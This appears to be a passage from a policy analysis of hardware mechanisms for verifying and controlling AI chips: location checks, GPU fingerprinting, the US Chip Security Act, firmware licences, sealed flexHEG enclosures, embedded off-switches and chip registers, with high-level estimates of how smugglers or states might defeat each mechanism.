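The server has to know which chip is replying, because otherwise an owner could move the chip and leave another machine to answer for it. The chip therefore signs its replies with a private key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting that key as the main security problem. Academic teams have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server chips, though a strict list of approved chips would limit what an owner could do with one stolen key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that people can evade location estimates based on delay when they have a reason to.

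Rolling back firmware helps an owner much less against location checks than against firmware licences. A chip without the location software doesn't respond to a check, and a missing response is a reason to investigate. To deceive the regulator, the owner has to produce a false response, which usually requires the chip's key. Location checks therefore depend more on keeping secrets than on preventing rollback, and fuses have a worse record of protecting secrets than of protecting version counts.

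A chip's failure to reply is still hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in a shipping crate. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore presents several options that could be ready in about a year, each as one component of enforcement.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, gives the most thorough public assessment of ways to track chips. CSET compared physical inspections, posting chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including timed signals. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more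 diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. It recommends using timed signals to find suspicious cases and sending inspectors to follow them up.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only system was feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, but CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the chips, so cost seems a weaker objection to location checks than security.

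Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the servers. It argues that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, but it still expects the checks to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

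### Identifying a chip without a key

If attackers can steal keys, a regulator might instead identify chips by physical differences that nobody can copy. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested this on GPUs, the graphics processors that most AI developers use. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike. In the test program, many parts of the chip try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

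Before a chip is sold, someone would run the program with many random numbers, called seeds, and record the resulting fingerprints. A server would later send one unused seed, compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one and time the reply. Using a new seed each time prevents an owner from replaying an old fingerprint.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests. The closest match was the right chip 98.8% of the time, and 100% when they took the better of the two test runs.

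Timing is a bigger problem than recognition, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who found a way to run the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, which could hide a move of up to about 4,300 kilometres. The running time would have to be predictable to better than one part in 10,000 to match the 20-mile accuracy of ordinary timed signals. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a faster or simulated version of the program would defeat the scheme, and they call for repeated attempts to break it.

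Tests on 24 rented chips do not show that fingerprints stay distinct across a million chips, or stable as a chip ages and changes temperature. Recording enough fingerprints looks manageable, since weekly checks for five years would need about 260 seeds, and running each seed eight times would take around 100 minutes per chip. Recording chips already sold would be harder, because the regulator would first have to find them and confirm each one's identity. Fingerprinting is a promising experiment, but it cannot replace keys yet.

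### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require.

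The committee's version gives everyone more time than the original did.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Rules for reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

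If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic mechanism could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

The Chip Security Act does not require firmware licences. One clause provides that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, quotes this clause in its defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, but says that the bill forbids these mechanisms, which the clause does not do.

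On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its deadlines could still change.

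Industry groups had opposed it. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and others told the House committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome", might cost too much without achieving their purpose, and needed a technical review first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

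Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced a location requirement of its own. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and supplies records for government audits. It tracks the chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement weakens the argument that location checks are impractical, but it applies to known customers, and a smuggler's shell company is unlikely to install the tool.

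### China's objections

Transformer links the tracking proposals to security concerns that Chinese authorities raised about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. A timed location check needs neither, but Nvidia worried that foreign customers would distrust any tracking, and critics of the bill think buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

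Firmware licences give China a stronger reason to object. If an American regulator held the key, it could halt Chinese data centres just by withholding new licences. A promise never to do so would be hard to rely on in a crisis, when it would matter most.

How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the control. For chips that China cannot legally buy, Chinese distrust costs Nvidia little, and Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Distrust matters more for sales to other countries, whose governments may share China's worries. It matters most for an international agreement, which China would have to join voluntarily.

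*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that honest buyers could use location reports to show that their chips had not gone to a banned customer, which might reduce their other paperwork.

### How long would a firmware licence have to last?

A licence has to withstand attack for as long as the chip is worth using. Suppose an AI chip stays useful for training and running the most advanced models for three to four years. If the maker sells the same chip for two years, the protection has to last five to six years from the first sale, because a permanent flaw found in an early unit also affects the last ones sold.

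In the earlier survival estimate, 39% to 58% of protections lasted three to six years, depending on the exact period and whether only scalable breaks count. On that record, a firmware licence would have roughly an even chance of lasting as long as the chips it controls.

Nvidia might do better than that, because several recent products from Apple and Microsoft lasted well over five years. Regulators could also issue new licences only to chips whose attestations show the latest firmware, an option console makers did not have. An owner who refused an update to keep an old flaw usable would then run out of licences, perhaps within 18 days. This would not help with a flaw in the boot ROM, or with one that attackers had already used to get around the licence.

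Attackers, however, have more to gain from unlocking AI chips than from unlocking game consoles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report of a deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia. If unlocking that many chips required $10 million of research, it would add about 3% to their price, whereas no console pirate could have recovered $10 million from 8,000 machines.

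### Smugglers, covert states and open defiance

The record supports different predictions for different opponents.

| Opponent | Firmware licence | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers and their customers | Probably keeps most licensed chips idle for at least a year, but may not last their useful life (moderate confidence) | Gives investigators leads, but does not stop the chips from working (high confidence) |
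| A state acting covertly | Probably fails within the chips' useful life (moderate confidence), at a date nobody can predict | Makes cheating slower and riskier if inspectors also visit (low to moderate confidence) |
| A state acting openly | Delays the state without stopping it (high confidence), by an unknown amount | Has almost no effect after the state's decision to cheat is public (high confidence) |

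Smugglers rarely have a chip laboratory, but they could buy a finished method, as people bought pirate television cards and chips for the Xbox 360. The one-year prediction therefore assumes that nobody soon sells a cheap, repeatable break. Six of the seventeen protections had a public break within about 14 months, and the market for smuggled chips is large. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

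Location checks would often detect smuggling only after the smuggler had disappeared. Shell companies import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and then vanish. When chips stop responding after delivery, investigators can still see which distributors keep supplying such customers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced likely routes through universities, Southeast Asian shipping and a $4.6 billion importer, all involving organisations that would find it harder to disappear. CSET points out that nobody can know in advance how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The leads would still be valuable, because investigators currently learn only about the schemes they happen to detect.

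A state acting covertly must do more than unlock its chips. The chips must keep returning believable answers, and the state must keep its engineers quiet and its buildings ready for inspection. If each chip has its own key and its own entry on a list, the state must compromise many chips without leaving traces. A single flaw that works on all of them would remove most of that difficulty, and the public might not hear of it for years. No public record shows a state defeating a control of this kind, so the moderate confidence that a licence would fail is based on the cheap attacks on server chips and on what states can spend.

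A state that openly leaves an agreement can ignore location checks. If its chips needed licences, they would run until their current and saved licences expired, then stop until its engineers bypassed the licence check. With 18-day licences and none saved, other governments would have between a few days and two and a half weeks before the chips stopped, plus however long the engineers needed. They could use that time to negotiate, cut off supplies of new chips or speed up their own work. If the state had secretly prepared a bypass before leaving, the delay could be close to zero.

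## What the record predicts for sealed enclosures and built-in off-switches

A firmware licence depends on whatever security a chip already has. Two proposals from 2025 would build stronger controls into new hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Embedded off-switches would put thousands of small locks inside the chip.

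Sealed enclosures and built-in off-switches have no public attack record. An early flexHEG prototype works from measurements of a chip's power use, and the off-switches exist only as proposals. Any prediction about either design therefore depends on analogy with older products.

### A second processor in the box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt them, and sign statements about them. A regulator could then learn that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without seeing the model or the exact amount used.

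The guarantee processor can check the AI chip's reports of what it computed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of one Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results.

Adding up the work of many chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip passes on only a running total, the first chip adds the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and reports 5,000, although only 3,000 took place. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes. A company could still disguise the results of earlier work as new data from outside,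 so auditors would have to check incoming data or the system would have to delay it. Ansari thinks verifying workloads on AI chips needs more research before regulators can use it.

The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip, where it would be hardest to tamper with, but only the chipmaker could put it there. *Technical Options* favours starting with the network card, which carries traffic between the chip and the rest of the data centre. Other companies can make these cards, and Amazon already makes its own.

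### Who can change the rules

The rules will probably need to change after the chips are sold, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. It would accept an update only if enough of the approved parties had signed it, for example four out of six governments. A small adjustment could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update can also change who has to sign the next one, so a group that gathers enough signatures once could exclude everyone else.

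An owner might avoid a new rule by never installing it. To prevent this, each flexHEG licence states the lowest permitted firmware version, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if its firmware is older or the licence has expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months, so an owner could keep a flawed version for up to that long. Licences could reach an isolated data centre through a one-way link that lets data in but not out.

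Some states may want a guarantee that nobody can ever switch their chips off completely. *Technical Options* considers a basic set of rules that always lets the chip run at reduced speed and that no update can revoke. But if someone found a flaw in those rules, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. The guarantee requires a version that nobody can withdraw, which is what anti-rollback is supposed to prevent.

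### Proving past use and binding future use

For checking past use, tamper evidence is enough, because a state that wants others to believe its records has to show inspectors intact enclosures.

A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor, because a state that breaks the promise openly doesn't mind leaving traces. *Technical Options* describes three ways to do this:

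- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Makers could add them to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses could close and leave the chip unable to work. Designers would have to build them into the chip from the start.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, could destroy the circuits. This is the most experimental of the three.

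Erasing a key is less destructive but also less reliable. An enclosure that derives a key from its walls could use it to encrypt the chip's firmware. Breaking a wall would then destroy the key and leave the chip unable to read its firmware. But a state that obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the chipmaker, could run every chip it had opened.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Otherwise, a flaw in the guarantee processor might let one state destroy another's data centres.

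### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Banks already use tamper-responsive enclosures, but their security modules are much easier to cool than AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that also surrounds the cooler needs a way for air or liquid to pass through, and any opening may help an attacker. Metal foam could let air through without leaving a straight path for tools. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall.

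AI chips also break down often enough to make permanent seals expensive. *Technical Options* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many of these problems may not have required anyone to open a machine, but any repair that does gives someone a chance to tamper with the hardware.

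Larger enclosures are easier to design but need opening more often. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, an enclosure with 72 chips, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, has a 1 − 0.95^72 chance of needing to be opened that year, or more than 97%. The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, but would have to pay for the spares.

A forum post, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, argues that destroying the chip is easy, but knowing when to do it is much harder. If the enclosure treats heat as a sign of attack, a broken air conditioner could destroy a data centre's chips. If it reacts only to extreme signals, attackers have more room to experiment. Attackers could also cause false alarms deliberately. In the post's hypothetical example, an executive abandons the system after replacing the data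 centre's chips five times.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even very rare false alarms add up. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm per century on average. A company with 100,000 enclosures would have 1,000 false alarms a year. If each false alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the company would lose $30 million a year, or 1% of what it paid for the chips. Over four years the loss would reach 4%. *Technical Options* guesses that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, and that the threshold would be 5% if regulations required the system.

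Repairs are a further problem, according to the forum post. If authorised staff need a key to open the box, the part that checks the key may fail, and then nobody can get in to fix it. The post concludes that a state with easy access to the chips would have little trouble defeating such protection. It offers no experiments to support this, but the two studies that favour these designs also treat heat, maintenance and false alarms as problems to be solved. The objections are strongest against enclosures that destroy the chip, because a false alarm from a tamper-evident seal leads only to an inspection.

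### Four to eight years

Protection built into the chip would arrive slowly. *Technical Options* estimates that makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. After the new chips launched, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old ones to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

If all the makers began serious work in January 2027, the protected chips would displace the older ones between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. This estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly. Slower growth would keep old chips competitive for longer, and outdated chips could still run existing models.

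Adding a network card and a tamper-evident enclosure to existing machines should be faster than adding an off-switch, which has to be built into the chip. *Technical Options* outlines a $10 million to $100 million project that could lead to deployment of the card and enclosure in two to four years if the parts fit together easily.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

In his firmware design, one chain of start-up checks protects the licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces it with thousands of independent security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right, and works as follows:

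1. When the chip starts, the block's allowance is zero and its operation is disabled.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The owner collects the numbers from all the blocks and sends them to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs each number with its private key, and the owner returns the signatures to the chip.
4. Each block checks its own signature with a public key fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
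5. The allowance falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops working until it gets a new licence.

The blocks take up very little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore add 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

The random numbers prevent replay. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be about 1 in 10^25. The chip doesn't need to record used licences, but it needs new ones every time it restarts, as in the version of the firmware design that uses random data. Each request from 10,000 blocks would contain 160 kilobytes of random-looking data, and the owner of an isolated data centre might worry that other information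 was leaving with it.

### Which old failures would this prevent?

The thirteen first breaks in the earlier comparison give a rough test of the design.

| Cause of the first break | Cases | Would embedded off-switches prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old data restored or replayed | 3 | Yes, if the random numbers are sound |
| Fault injection | 2 | Much harder, because the attacker has to disturb thousands of blocks |
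| A check that leaked its progress | 1 | Yes, because the check uses no secret |
| Lost or copied keys | 2 | Partly: the chip holds no secret, but the authority does |
| Boot ROM flaw | 3 | Not reliably, because the blocks could share a permanent flaw of their own |
| A mistaken release by the maker | 1 | No, because the authority could also make mistakes |
| Unknown | 1 | Unknown |

The design deals well with the causes of six of the twelve breaks whose cause is public. That is encouraging, but designers who know how earlier products failed can still make new mistakes. AMD's version-dependent keys, for example, solved one problem, but a different attack soon broke them.

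### Many blocks, one flaw

An attacker normally needs only one attack to work. Petrie argues that embedded off-switches reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to defeat nearly every block without damaging the chip.

Whether this is right depends on how independent the blocks are. If an attacker has to alter each one separately and succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of altering all 10,000 is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. But if the blocks are identical and their design has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, the attacker has at least a 10% chance of altering all of them, however many there are.

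Many of the worst breaks were of the second kind, including the boot ROM flaws in the Switch and several generations of iPhone. In those products, the same check was copied across many devices, so one mistake affected them all. Petrie's blocks would repeat a check within a single chip, and a mistake in it would likewise affect every copy.

Petrie recognises this and proposes mixing blocks that use different signature methods, blocks that use secret keys and blocks that use no cryptography. If three designs each had an independent 10% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that all three had one would be 0.1%. In practice, the same engineers, design tools and factory might produce all three. Even a 2% chance of a mistake common to all of them would then account for almost all of the risk.

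Some alternatives also bring back a stored secret. The version without cryptography keeps 10,000 secret bits in antifuses and reveals 50 of them with each licence. After 100 licences, an attacker might know half of the bits and need about 2^25 guesses to forge the next licence, or about a year at one guess per second. But an attacker who could read the antifuses wouldn't have to guess, and IOActive has already read the antifuses of a much cheaper chip.

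The original Xbox One is a better precedent for Petrie's argument, because its attacker had to cause two unlikely errors in a row. Petrie's blocks would also be small, like that console's boot ROM, so their designers could examine them thoroughly. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that people can write software without exploitable bugs. If people can do the same for a circuit of 40,000 transistors, a shared flaw becomes much less likely, though a proof that the design is correct would not reveal a change made at the factory.

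The blocks are circuits, so they have no older version for an attacker to restore, but their maker can't update them either. A flaw found after the chips went on sale would last as long as the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests varying the design between chips and replacing it with each generation, so that a single discovery would expose only some of them.

The authority's private key is another single point of failure, as it is in the firmware design. Petrie would again divide control of the key among several parties and also use different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. Losing every copy of the keys would be just as serious, because all the chips would stop. The authority therefore needs backups and must guard each one.

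A compromised supplier could also build in a way around the blocks before production. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex.

Petrie designed the off-switches mainly to stop a secret non-state project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That budget comes to $100,000 per chip, several times the $30,000 price assumed above. At that cost, smugglers would need a shared flaw or a stolen key to make a profit. Off-switches would probably withstand smugglers for longer than firmware licences would (moderate confidence), because they rule out several of the cheapest attacks.

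Petrie treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case. If the state had to edit every chip, off-switches could delay it for much longer than a firmware licence would, possibly for most of the chips' useful life, but they might not delay it at all if it had found a shared flaw or stolen the keys in advance. The record is a poor guide to which outcome is more likely, so any prediction about a state deserves low confidence.

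A tamper-evident flexHEG enclosure would probably make large-scale cheating risky for a state that wants to avoid detection, provided that inspectors visit often and can recognise an opened box (low to moderate confidence). To withstand a state, a tamper-responsive enclosure would have to be better than the best now on sale, which states can probably defeat.

### Inspectors and chip registers

The forum post that criticises self-destructing chips proposes keeping AI chips in a guarded data centre instead, possibly one that several parties monitor together. Noticing a break-in is much easier than preventing one, and with guards present the chip's own protection only has to slow a thief down. Staff can open the enclosures for repairs, and designers do not have to find every bug in advance. The arrangement works only if the parties have agreed on a serious response to a break-in.

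*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes a similar approach. Checking compliance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. If these cannot show that a data centre is obeying the rules, its operator must switch off the chips, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. A flaw in the chips' protection would then be a reason to shut them down rather than the end of the agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between the data centre and the outside world instead of relying on each chip.

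All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI developers learn to do more with less hardware.

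Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It identified the data centres that held 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but not the other 4.5 million. Satellites can reliably find a site that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

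A register that follows each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would keep the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. Off-switches would also help, since a stolen chip would soon run out of licences. Neither flexHEG nor off-switches would affect undeclared chips made before the new hardware existed, and a delay of 3.7 to 7.9 years could leave many millions of those. Governments could start registering chips now, without waiting for either design.
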